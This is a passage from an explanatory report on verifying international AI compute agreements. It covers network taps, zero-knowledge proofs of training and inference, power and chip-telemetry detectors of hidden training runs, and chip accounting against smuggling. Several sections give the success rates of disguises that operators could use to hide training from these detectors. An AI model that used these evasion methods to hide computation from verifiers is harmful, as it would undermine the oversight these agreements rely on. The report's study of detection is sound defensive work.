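The outer taps are cheap because text takes up little space. In the worst case above, with about 200 bytes of packaging around each token, 200,000 chips would send out 80 gigabytes per second, which fits on seven 100-gigabit links. The prover would have to store about seven petabytes a day. Cankaya and colleagues expect this storage to cost a negligible fraction of the data center's budget.

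Both cost estimates could change. The lower one assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the customers' traffic, but the actual ratio is still unknown. Inside the data center, splitting the light in a fiber weakens the signal, and engineers do not yet know whether they would need amplifiers. Some chips communicate over copper cables, which a simple splitter cannot tap. Cankaya expects a solution for copper to be expensive and to take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

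On these figures, even the internal taps would easily meet the 10% target, though at the upper end they would miss the 1% ideal. Guards, isolated rooms and additional computers would add to the cost. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trading traffic, so the taps are fairly mature. Securing them against both the company that owns the building and the foreign government that installed them has not been tested.

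### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing

Two companies have moved parts of this work onto real hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after July 2026, describes both projects.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, a statistical method for checking inference that tolerates small numerical differences. The pilot should show whether taps and recomputation work together, but it does not re-execute training.

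Amodo is also working on packet fingerprinting, power analysis and memory wipes. In a memory wipe, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it under a tight deadline. If something else has secretly been kept in memory, the random data will not all fit, and the machine cannot reliably return the requested pieces. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and describes Amodo's experiments as early work.

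Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed for verification methods on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to find weaknesses, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. This could produce better evidence than a company's tests of its own product, because Lucid cannot quietly drop a test that goes badly.

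Amodo's account gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for either project. The pilots therefore show that teams can assemble the equipment and have begun testing it, but not yet how well it would detect a violation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't need a computer that handles the prover's data. The prover expresses a computation as a large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them, without revealing the numbers. The verifier can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes far more work than the original computation.

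Proving training takes especially heavy computation because training includes a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight, and the update itself. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training iteration of VGG-11, an image classifier with ten million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 iterations would take about 2.8 years, for a model about 40,000 times smaller than Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

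A later system, VeriLoRA, can prove one step of LoRA training on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds. LoRA is a lighter form of training that adds a small set of weights to the model and trains only those. For full training, Baker and colleagues reported an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times the original computation.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that a different design could cut this overhead by a factor of about 100,000. Before training, the prover commits to a description of the model and procedure, the dataset, and the starting weights. During training, software fingerprints six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and network taps separately fingerprint the traffic between servers. Without the taps, a prover could invent a consistent set of records for a computation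 that never took place.

When the verifier selects a step, the prover loads the saved weights and repeats the step on its own chips. It then proves that a random sample of the resulting numbers is correct, which takes much less computation than proving all of them. If at least 1% of the numbers are wrong, a sample of 4,605 has about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing the error. The proof covers the arithmetic the chips performed, including rounding, whereas earlier systems proved a version of the model converted to whole numbers.

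The design produces three kinds of proof. A genesis proof covers one step at the start, on examples that the verifier picks at random, and confirms that the declared procedure really runs. Step proofs check moments chosen at random during the run. Attestations add limits that the prover declared in advance. For a compute cap, each step adds its FLOP to a running total, F:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + FLOP used in step t

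The prover can produce a valid proof only if F(t) is within the declared limit. A declared run would therefore have to stay within the FLOP threshold throughout, and the proof would reveal nothing about the model's architecture beyond its number of layers and rough size. This method would not detect another run on different chips.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of 2 to 10% for a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a training budget of $100 million. Making training deterministic accounts for most of this, at 1.6 to 8.2%, and fingerprinting adds 0.5 to 1.5%. Storing the weights from the latest 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, which they consider negligible. The determinism figures are a large extrapolation from tests of a seven-billion-parameter model on eight chips. The total also excludes the extra overhead when developers split individual layers among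 chips, as they often do in large runs.

Producing the proofs costs extra. By their figures, a proof for one full step involves about 2.6 × 10^13 constraints, the elementary equations that the prover must satisfy, and 1,024 chips could process 10^9 constraints per second:

2.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^9 = 26,000 seconds, or about 7 hours

Proving 300 full steps would keep those chips busy for about 90 days, or 2.2 million chip-hours. That is more than a fifth of the roughly ten million chip-hours they assume for training. They expect verification to use a fraction of a percent of the training budget, which would be possible only if most checks covered a small part of a step.

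The design doesn't yet cover several features of current frontier training, namely reinforcement learning, training at several sites, and sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token. It wouldn't cover Reflection's model Beam, both because Beam is sparse and because it went through extensive reinforcement learning.

Even for the simpler models that the design covers, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's complete backward pass in the arithmetic that chips actually use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their riskiest milestone and have set an initial target of a model with just one million parameters. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

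Hardware errors also make verification harder, because a cheater might try to pass off deliberate changes as errors. The paper estimates that an honest run on this scale would contain 100 to 1,000 silent errors. Despite its title, the paper offers a plausible design rather than a demonstration. It lists 13 open problems and estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months if work on them is coordinated.

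### Proving a checkpoint's score

*zkLLMPoT* avoids the computation needed to prove training by proving only a finished checkpoint's score on test text. The prover commits to the checkpoint before the verifier chooses the text, so the prover cannot adjust the weights to fit it. The prover then runs the model on the text and proves the score.

Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. These times are for a 512-token passage on a single Nvidia A100 chip. They were calculated by adding up the times of separately tested operations, using artificial data with the dimensions of real models, rather than by timing one complete proof of a working model.

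Commitment takes longer, at 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. If that rate held, committing to a model with 405 billion parameters would take 14 to 16 hours on the same chip. This would be acceptable for a final model but slow for the thousands of checkpoints in a training transcript.

The proof can show that a checkpoint performs better than an earlier one, or that it reaches a required score on a safety test. It does not show how the prover obtained the weights, what data it used or how many FLOP the training took. A prover could exceed a compute cap while training a model and still produce a valid proof of its score.

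The method in *zkLLMPoT* might still help a verifier check data claims. Without exposing the weights, it could prove the errors that Choi and colleagues' memorization tests compare. But the verifier would have to know the text of the items it tested, so those items would no longer be secret.

### FlashProve

The largest working system, FlashProve, applies to inference and proves that a particular model produced a particular reply without revealing the model's weights. Anthropic released it on November 2, 2026, as an open-source research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare.

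Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports tests on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a sparse model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. On one H100, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second, using 72 to 94 times as much chip time as ordinary software needs for the same text. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. The prover also takes 39 minutes to prepare each model, and that preparation covers about 16 million requests.

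FlashProve would need about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

The remaining overhead matters less if the verifier checks only a sample of requests. Cankaya calculated in June that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day with an older system, zkLLM, on a 13-billion-parameter model. If every sampled request passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of a large service's requests broke the rules. At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 could produce about 9,300 proofs a day, enough for almost the same assurance.

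FlashProve is not yet ready for everyday use. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain. It also requires a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and chooses its output in a fixed way. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared that version with 192 replies from ordinary software, and none matched at every token. A provider would have to change how it serves the model before customers could use exact proofs. Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to use it commercially.

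FlashProve does not prove anything about how a model was trained. It might eventually help with reinforcement learning, where most of the chips generate attempts by running the model. For now, those attempts are often too long for FlashProve, and they normally involve random choices that it does not support. Proving the weight updates would remain a separate problem.

Even if proofs of training matched FlashProve's overhead, proving every step would multiply the cost of a run by more than 70. Proving one step in a thousand would add about 7 to 9%. Any affordable proof of frontier training is therefore likely to rely on sampling, which would make very small violations hard to catch, as they are with re-execution.

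### Sealed rooms compared with proofs

The table compares Cankaya's sealed room with the training proofs that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose.

| | Sealed room | Zero-knowledge proof of training |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles the plaintext | Computers from the prover, the verifier and a third party | The prover alone |
| What the parties must trust | The guards, the optical parts, and that the clusters do not share a flaw | The cryptography, the public checking program, and the taps |
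| Estimated cost | Under 0.01% to 1.5% of the data center for taps, plus rooms and guards | 2–10% of the training cost, plus the proofs |
| Readiness | Pilots of some components under way | No demonstration on a complete language model; proof of concept in about three years |

The cost figures are not directly comparable. The sealed room's design also assumes deterministic computation, but the estimates for taps leave out any training slowdown this causes.

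The strongest reason to prefer a proof is that the prover never has to put its weights into a machine its rival chose. But physical monitoring is still necessary, because a proof can show that a computation is correct but not that the chips did nothing else. The method from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues requires taps between servers, and a verifier looking for undeclared work would still need guards and an account of how the prover used the remaining chips.

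The sealed room is the more realistic option for an agreement in the next year or two, because it relies mostly on existing equipment and re-execution already works on real models. Cankaya also treats the sealed room as the main plan, with zero-knowledge proofs as the alternative if they mature. These proofs have recently improved quickly for inference, which is a good reason to keep that alternative open, although proofs for training may not improve as fast.

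Governments could begin installing taps before choosing between the two approaches, because both start from commitments that the prover cannot later change. But they would need to agree early on the format of those commitments. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not yet found a standard way to match the data on a network cable with the numbers inside a training step, and records without such a match may be of little use to a future proof.

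## Experiments on detecting training from power and telemetry

Re-execution and proofs can confirm the work a prover declares, but a verifier also needs to know what the other chips in the data center were doing. Several researchers have tested whether physical measurements can reveal this, mostly by recording how much electricity the chips draw. A meter on the building's power supply does not read model weights, data or customer messages, and a verifier could add one to an existing data center without network taps or new chips.

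### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, every chip must finish its share of a step before any chip can start the next. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, by Ko and Zhu (2025), divides each step into two phases. The chips first compute at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. Computing takes up 55 to 80% of the cycle, which typically lasts about a second. In an example from *EasyRider* (2026), a job on 50,000 chips draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while exchanging results.

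*A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that thousands of chips swing together instead of averaging each other out. Suppose 10,000 chips each vary by 300 watts. If they vary in step, the total varies by 3 megawatts. If they vary independently, rises at some chips cancel falls at others, and the total typically varies by about

300 × √10,000 = 30,000 watts

This is 30 kilowatts, or 1% as much.

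Inference behaves more like the independent case. Customers send requests at irregular times, and the software adds requests to each group and removes them as it runs. Power use still fluctuates, with short bursts when a model reads a new prompt, but the fluctuations have no steady frequency.

Operators of ordinary training runs cannot easily avoid running their chips in lockstep. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 chips. Letting each chip manage its own power settings did not work because one slow chip delayed the whole job. Instead, when a power line is overloaded, Meta lowers the power limits for all the chips on it together.

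### Finding the rhythm from outside the building

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues presented a detector for this rhythm in the power supply of a whole data center. They tested it on simulated data because companies keep facility-scale measurements private. In the simulation, one large training run used 90% of the AI power and eight smaller jobs shared the rest. The comparison case replaced the large run with inference.

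The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. An overheating chip or a congested network can lengthen every step for minutes or hours. A test for a single fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then searches for a path, with one frequency per frame, that gives the highest score:

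score = (total strength along the path − total penalty for frequency changes) ÷ number of frames

Training produces a strong peak whose frequency changes slowly, so the path can follow it with little penalty. Inference produces only chance peaks at scattered frequencies, and the penalty for jumping between them keeps the score low.

When the operator made no attempt to hide, the detector found every run at moderate drift and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested, with a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window. The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33%.

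The simulation may understate how easy training is to detect, because it uses power drops of about 30% between phases, whereas *EasyRider* reports drops of 80%. The model of inference is less certain, because Kimpson and colleagues had to invent it and have not compared it with measurements from real servers. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate would be higher.

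### What concealment costs

The next tests assumed an operator who knows exactly how the detector works but cannot tamper with the meter. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising a run, using 46 settings in total. The detector still found training in at least 95% of windows at 43 of those settings.

To reach a verdict on a whole run, the method first calculates p for each window, the probability that an honest facility would score at least as high. It then multiplies the evidence so far by

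1 ÷ (2√p)

and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window with p = 1% multiplies the evidence by 5, while one with p = 50% multiplies it by about 0.7. Five windows in a row at 1% give 5^5 = 3,125, so the alarm would sound within 25 minutes. If the windows are independent, the chance of ever accusing an honest facility stays below 0.1%, however long the verifier watches.

The two most effective disguises gave these results over a simulated day:

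| | Cheaper disguise | Costlier disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows in which training stayed hidden | 73% | 55% |
| Runs caught within one hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 75% | 100% |
| Runs caught within a day | 87% | 100% |
| Extra computation to train an equally good model | 93% | 267% |

The more demanding disguise therefore gains the operator very little. With the less demanding one, 13% of runs escaped detection, and watching for longer would not have helped with nearly all of those, because the evidence against them did not build up over time. The 87% detection rate is an average over runs with randomly chosen characteristics, so an operator who could choose favorable ones would escape more often. Deterring the cheater in the earlier example, whose gain is four times its loss, requires a detection probability above 80%, so 87% leaves only a small margin.

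The extra computation helps the verifier even when the detector fails. With 93% more computation, a 10^26 FLOP run that takes 10,000 H100 chips 289 days would take about 558 days, leaving more time for inspections, informants or other sensors to detect the run. Better tuning reduced the increase to 81%. However, Kimpson and colleagues measured the increase on a model with only 30 million parameters, and nobody knows whether it would be similar for a frontier model.

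### Look-alikes and missed training

The detector recognizes a regular cycle of high and low power, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues tested three more elaborate classifiers on simulated recordings of five loads that trained no model. These loads included a non-AI calculation with a similar cycle, inference requests arriving in regular waves, and the hardware's own power-management cycle. The classifiers labeled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. More frequent readings would not distinguish two kinds of work that draw power in the same way.

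A verifier could keep a list of the harmless rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. The verifier would need access to the site to compile the list, and a cheater who learned its contents could try to make training resemble one of those rhythms. An alarm is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of a violation. The verifier could then use re-execution or network records to establish what the chips were doing.

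Training can also lack the rhythm when it is asynchronous, meaning that the chips do not all wait for one another at every step. The share of simulated asynchronous runs caught ranged from 47% to 100% across the three classifiers. Kimpson and colleagues limit their main claims to synchronous training.

During reinforcement learning, most of the chips run inference, as they did for Beam, so a detector could classify their workloads correctly and still miss most of the computation that went into the model.

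Honest operators also have reasons to smooth out the rhythmic swings in their power draw. Large swings can destabilize the grid, and according to *EasyRider*, some new data centers have been refused permission because of them. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack that turns sudden drops into gradual changes over tens of seconds. If such equipment becomes common, a meter at the edge of the site may record very little of this rhythm. The verifier would then have to put its meters between the smoothing equipment and the chips, possibly inside the racks.

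Power grid measurements might reveal a training run spread over several sites. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, compare the readings that utilities already collect every second from their substations. Their index measures how much of the variation in these readings follows a single shared pattern. For three substations, it is one third if the readings vary independently and 1 if they move exactly together. The method could also show which sites were taking part. Chaudhary and colleagues have tested it only on a simulated grid with three data centers, and they designed it to protect the grid rather than to enforce rules on AI.

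### Measuring individual chips

Sensors closer to the chips give more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took about ten million readings per second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

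On a single chip, the clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during the weight update. Memory speed limits this phase, so the arithmetic circuits do less. The probe cannot rely on the communication pause because a single chip has no other chips to wait for.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% for the hardest. Adding a rule that checks for the weight update raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%, but added some false alarms on new recordings. In the examples measured, the disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69%, so the same run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

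A cheaper approach uses sensors that the chips already contain. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine counters once per second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their data covered 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, with up to eight chips per run. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It raised a false alarm in about 3% of the half-minute windows without training, so a verifier would have to combine results from many windows before acting.

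Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly cite the 98.2% as a measure of performance against unfamiliar disguises. To measure that performance, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. They then tested it on each family after leaving that family out of its training. Average accuracy was 92.2%, or 95.2% without the attacks that exploited knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. The classifier caught 43 to 87% of cases involving those attacks.

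The classifier caught every case of a disguise it had trained on, so whichever side moved last had the advantage. Between rival states, the monitored side may normally have access to the classifier, because each government would probably insist on examining any monitoring software before allowing it into its data centers. Rahman and Tajdari treat such access as a disaster scenario in which the classifier has been stolen.

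### Whose readings can the verifier trust?

Built-in counters have a more basic weakness because the operator controls the software that reports their readings. A dishonest operator could invent readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed transmissions and protected monitoring software. A cloud company controls its machines, so it could use the counters fairly safely to check its customers, but a foreign inspector could not yet rely on them.

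An external probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to attach one to each monitored chip and guard it, probably with inspectors permanently on site. The probe may also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar signals to work out a model's structure and even its weights. A meter for the whole building would reveal much less but give the verifier less evidence.

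Wall power measurements and GPU counters could support each other. In 49 tests on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari also measured power at the wall socket. Some methods of disguising training made the CPU work much harder, which the wall meter registered but the GPU's counters did not.

### Checking a chip against its declared work

A classifier trained on one set of recordings may fail on another. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from the same type of chip. One version caught all three runs that used a disguise new to it, but it also mistook every recording of a model reading prompts for training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed one of the disguised runs completely.

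Kimpson proposes a different test, which checks whether a chip is doing anything other than its declared work. The verifier first records the chip's electric current during each permitted activity, then raises an alarm when later readings do not resemble those recordings, so building the detector requires no examples of forbidden training. On one H200, the method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a typical delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but less than half an hour of that was active inference, which is too little to rule out several false alarms an hour on a busy chip.

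The method depends on the quality of its reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. A different defect in the reference made the monitor miss all 188 episodes while raising no false alarms, so a monitor that raises no alarms may be broken. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings, repeat them on several days and regularly test the monitor with known training, including training that is hard to distinguish from the permitted work.

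An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor flagged harmless non-AI calculations as readily as it flagged training, so the method suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything they run. It has been tried with only one small model, of 168 million parameters, and a busy data center would have far more activities to record.

| Study | Sensor | Data | What the verifier must trust | Result |
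|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter on the building's power supply | Simulated data center | The meter and its position | At least 96% of windows without concealment; 87% of runs within a day against the most evasive disguise |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on a chip's power cables | 1,610 recordings from one chip | The probe and whoever guards it | 97% accuracy; 48–88% detection of the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
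| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chip | 1,404 runs on up to eight chips | The chip and the software that reports its readings | 98.2% accuracy; 43–87% on the hardest disguises |
| Kimpson | Probe on a chip's power cables | 23.4 hours from one chip | The probe and the reference recordings | All 188 hidden episodes caught |

These percentages cannot be used to rank the methods, because they come from different tasks, with different disguises and recording lengths. None comes from a real training run on thousands of chips.

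### Detecting training and measuring its size

Detecting a training run is not enough to enforce a rule that bans large runs but permits small ones. The rhythm can show that a run is under way and how long it lasts, but not how many operations it performs, and smaller, lawful runs have rhythms too.

Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies widely, so total energy use gives only a loose estimate of the number of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia's A100 chip of between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on how many bits the chip uses for each number. At those rates, one gigawatt-hour could power anything from 1.8 × 10^23 to 4.6 × 10^24 operations. Even when all the numbers had 16 bits, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two with the data.

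Kimpson and colleagues used these measurements to calculate how much hidden work a power meter could miss. They define β as the largest amount of hidden computation that the energy reading cannot rule out, divided by the most computation the machine could do in the same period in the declared number format. A β of 0.1 means hidden work equal to 10% of the machine's capacity could go undetected. β depends on how busy the declared work keeps the machine, and β* is its highest value across all levels of use.

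In their main example, the verifier knows that the declared work really took place and that it used 16-bit numbers. Let h be the share of capacity that this work takes up. Uncertainty about its energy cost and about the chip's overhead leaves room for hidden work of up to 2.14h + 0.26. The hidden work must also fit into the machine's spare time, which limits it to 2(1 − h), because some number formats run twice as fast as the declared one. The smaller limit applies:

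β = the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

Both limits equal 1.16 at h = 0.42, so β* = 1.16. The energy reading therefore cannot rule out that a chip whose declared work took up 42% of its capacity also did hidden work worth 116% of its capacity.

The upper limit of 1.16 is deliberately cautious because it assumes that everything favors the cheater at once. In an experiment on a real chip, Kimpson and colleagues hid work worth 41% of capacity (0.41) without exceeding the energy that an honest run might use. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower value is far too high for a meter alone to enforce a compute cap.

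Additional checks and assumptions lower the limit. The last column applies each value to 10,000 H100 chips running at peak speed, on the untested assumption that β* is the same for them.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, added row by row | β* | Time to hide 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 | 100 days |
| Its energy cost, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 340 days |
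| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two measured pieces of a real language model | 0.071 | 4.5 years |
| The chip is never cold and idle during the period | 0.059 | 5.4 years |

Re-running the declared work helps because the verifier no longer has to guess how much energy that work should use. But energy use also depends on the chip's voltage, which changes with its clock speed, and inspectors have no practical way to observe either from outside. Without that information, β* would stay at about 1. The 0.34 figure also depends on the assumption that the verifier's chips use almost the same energy as the prover's. The results in the last two rows depend on assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip that a cheater might be able to violate.

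Kimpson and colleagues took their readings from the A100's internal energy counter, not an external meter, and have not extended the calculation to a building full of chips. They also used only the total energy and ignored moment-to-moment changes in power, which can reveal training that the total would miss. In the simulated data center, their detector still found every run that drew only 20% of the AI power.

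## How much computing power could stay hidden

Power meters, network taps and re-execution only work at data centers that the verifier knows about, so a government could train a model on secret chips and still pass every check at its declared sites. To rule this out (subgoal 2.B in Baker and colleagues' scheme), the verifier can search for secret sites, or count the world's AI chips and work out how many are missing.

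### Counting chips

Chip accounting tracks AI chips from the factory to the data center. The verifier starts with production records, follows each chip through every sale, and visits data centers to check serial numbers. What remains is the possible size of a hidden stock:

missing chips = chips made − chips found in place − chips confirmed destroyed

The Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends chip regulation and compares it to American controls on addictive medicines. Chip factories, their customers and the data centers housing the chips would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. The essay's guess is that this would add a few percent to the price of a chip.

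Accounting has several advantages over searching. There are few factories to watch, because TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Chips also can't be copied, whereas a better training method can spread to a secret project. Most importantly, the verifier can use a count to work out how much it has failed to find. When a satellite search finds nothing, the verifier can't tell whether there was nothing to find or it was well hidden.

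The hardest chips to count are those sold before anyone kept suitable records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty and an appendix on locating existing chips and bringing them under monitoring. Owners could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips and owners report 2% of them as broken each year. If the verifier accepted these reports without checking, up to 400,000 working chips could be hidden each year. Inspectors would need to see the broken chips or witness their destruction.

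### Searching for secret sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centers. Five are national technical means, which a state can use with little or no access to the suspected country. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and deliveries, and infrared cameras can pick up heat. Analysts can also look for unexplained electricity use in their own measurements or in grid data obtained by spies.

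Wasil and colleagues suggest converting a site's energy use into a rough number of operations, but the later A100 measurements show how rough that number would be. An unexplained load of 100 megawatts would still be a good reason to ask for an inspection.

The survey also lists ways to evade each method. A state could build underground, release the heat into a large body of water, or put the data center inside a power plant, where its electricity use would be harder to notice. It could also divide the chips among several smaller sites.

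Satellite images are more useful for checking known sites than for finding unknown ones. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined two data centers whose locations were already known, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that company announcements did not always match the activity at the sites.

Public searches for AI data centers are still far from complete. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026), a directory built from satellite images, permits and other records, covered 75 sites in August 2026. In November 2025, Epoch estimated that the sites it had listed by then held about 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more.

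### What 1.5% of the world's chips could train

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. The plan depends on knowing where almost all AI chips are. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the agreement would track 98.5% of chips.

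A chip can be in a large data center without any foreign inspector knowing about it, so the 99% describes what governments could declare, while the 98.5% describes what the plan would achieve. Neither figure comes from an inventory of today's chips, because nobody has made one.

The group also estimates that if China began secretly diverting chips a year before the agreement, and the United States enforced the plan competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without leaving unambiguous evidence. Larsen (2026) says in *Plan A*, a list of topics for further research, that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

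A small percentage is still a lot of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster chip counts as several. The world total was therefore about 22 million, and 1.5% of it was about 330,000. At 40% of peak speed, they would perform

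330,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP per second

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about nine days. The table shows what happens if one cheater controls only part of the untracked stock.

| Share of untracked chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 330,000 | 9 days | 2.9 months |
| One tenth | 33,000 | 2.9 months | 29 months |
| One hundredth | 3,300 | 29 months | 24 years |

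Satellites provide some protection against the larger clusters. Every 10,000 H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts, so 330,000 would draw about 330 megawatts, far above the level at which satellites reliably find a site. To stay below that level, the cheater would have to spread the chips over at least 33 sites.

The lower the limit on a training run, the more of the world's AI computing power a verifier has to track. In the earlier example, 10,000 hidden H100s took 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so two reliable inspections a year were just enough. Those chips are only 0.045% of the world total. If one cheater could control all untracked computing power, a verifier would have to track more than 99.95% of the world total to have the same 289 days. For a limit of 10^27 FLOP, it would have to track about 99.5%. Tracking 98.5% would give it that much time only if the limit were about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

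Whether 330,000 hidden chips are too many also depends on the purpose of the agreement. The AI Futures Project expects that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared projects, which would have far more computing power and continue to advance. But if all countries had paused, the secret project would not need to outpace anyone to move ahead. A tracking rate that is high enough for an agreement to advance slowly could therefore be too low for an agreement to pause.

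The number of hidden chips will also grow with the world's stock, even if the hidden share stays the same. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for a secret project is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody discovers it. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in 19 days.

### What smuggling shows about present accounting

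American export controls are a test of how well governments and companies track chips today. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about a third of China's AI computing power. On the central estimate, about 3% of the world's AI computing power evaded the controls, twice the share that Plan A would leave untracked.

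Epoch reached this estimate in two ways. First, it took the chips that had allegedly left legal supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it estimated the size of the Chinese gray market from the number of sellers and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but both methods rely on guesses about what investigators missed. Epoch's median assumption is that they detect about a quarter of diverted computing power.

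Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's median for that year was 169,000.

The largest smuggling cases show where chip accounting fails. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. Even when chips are inspected at installation, they may be somewhere else a year later. In another case, a broker's order for $120 million worth of chips was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch still counts those 2,400 chips as smuggled.

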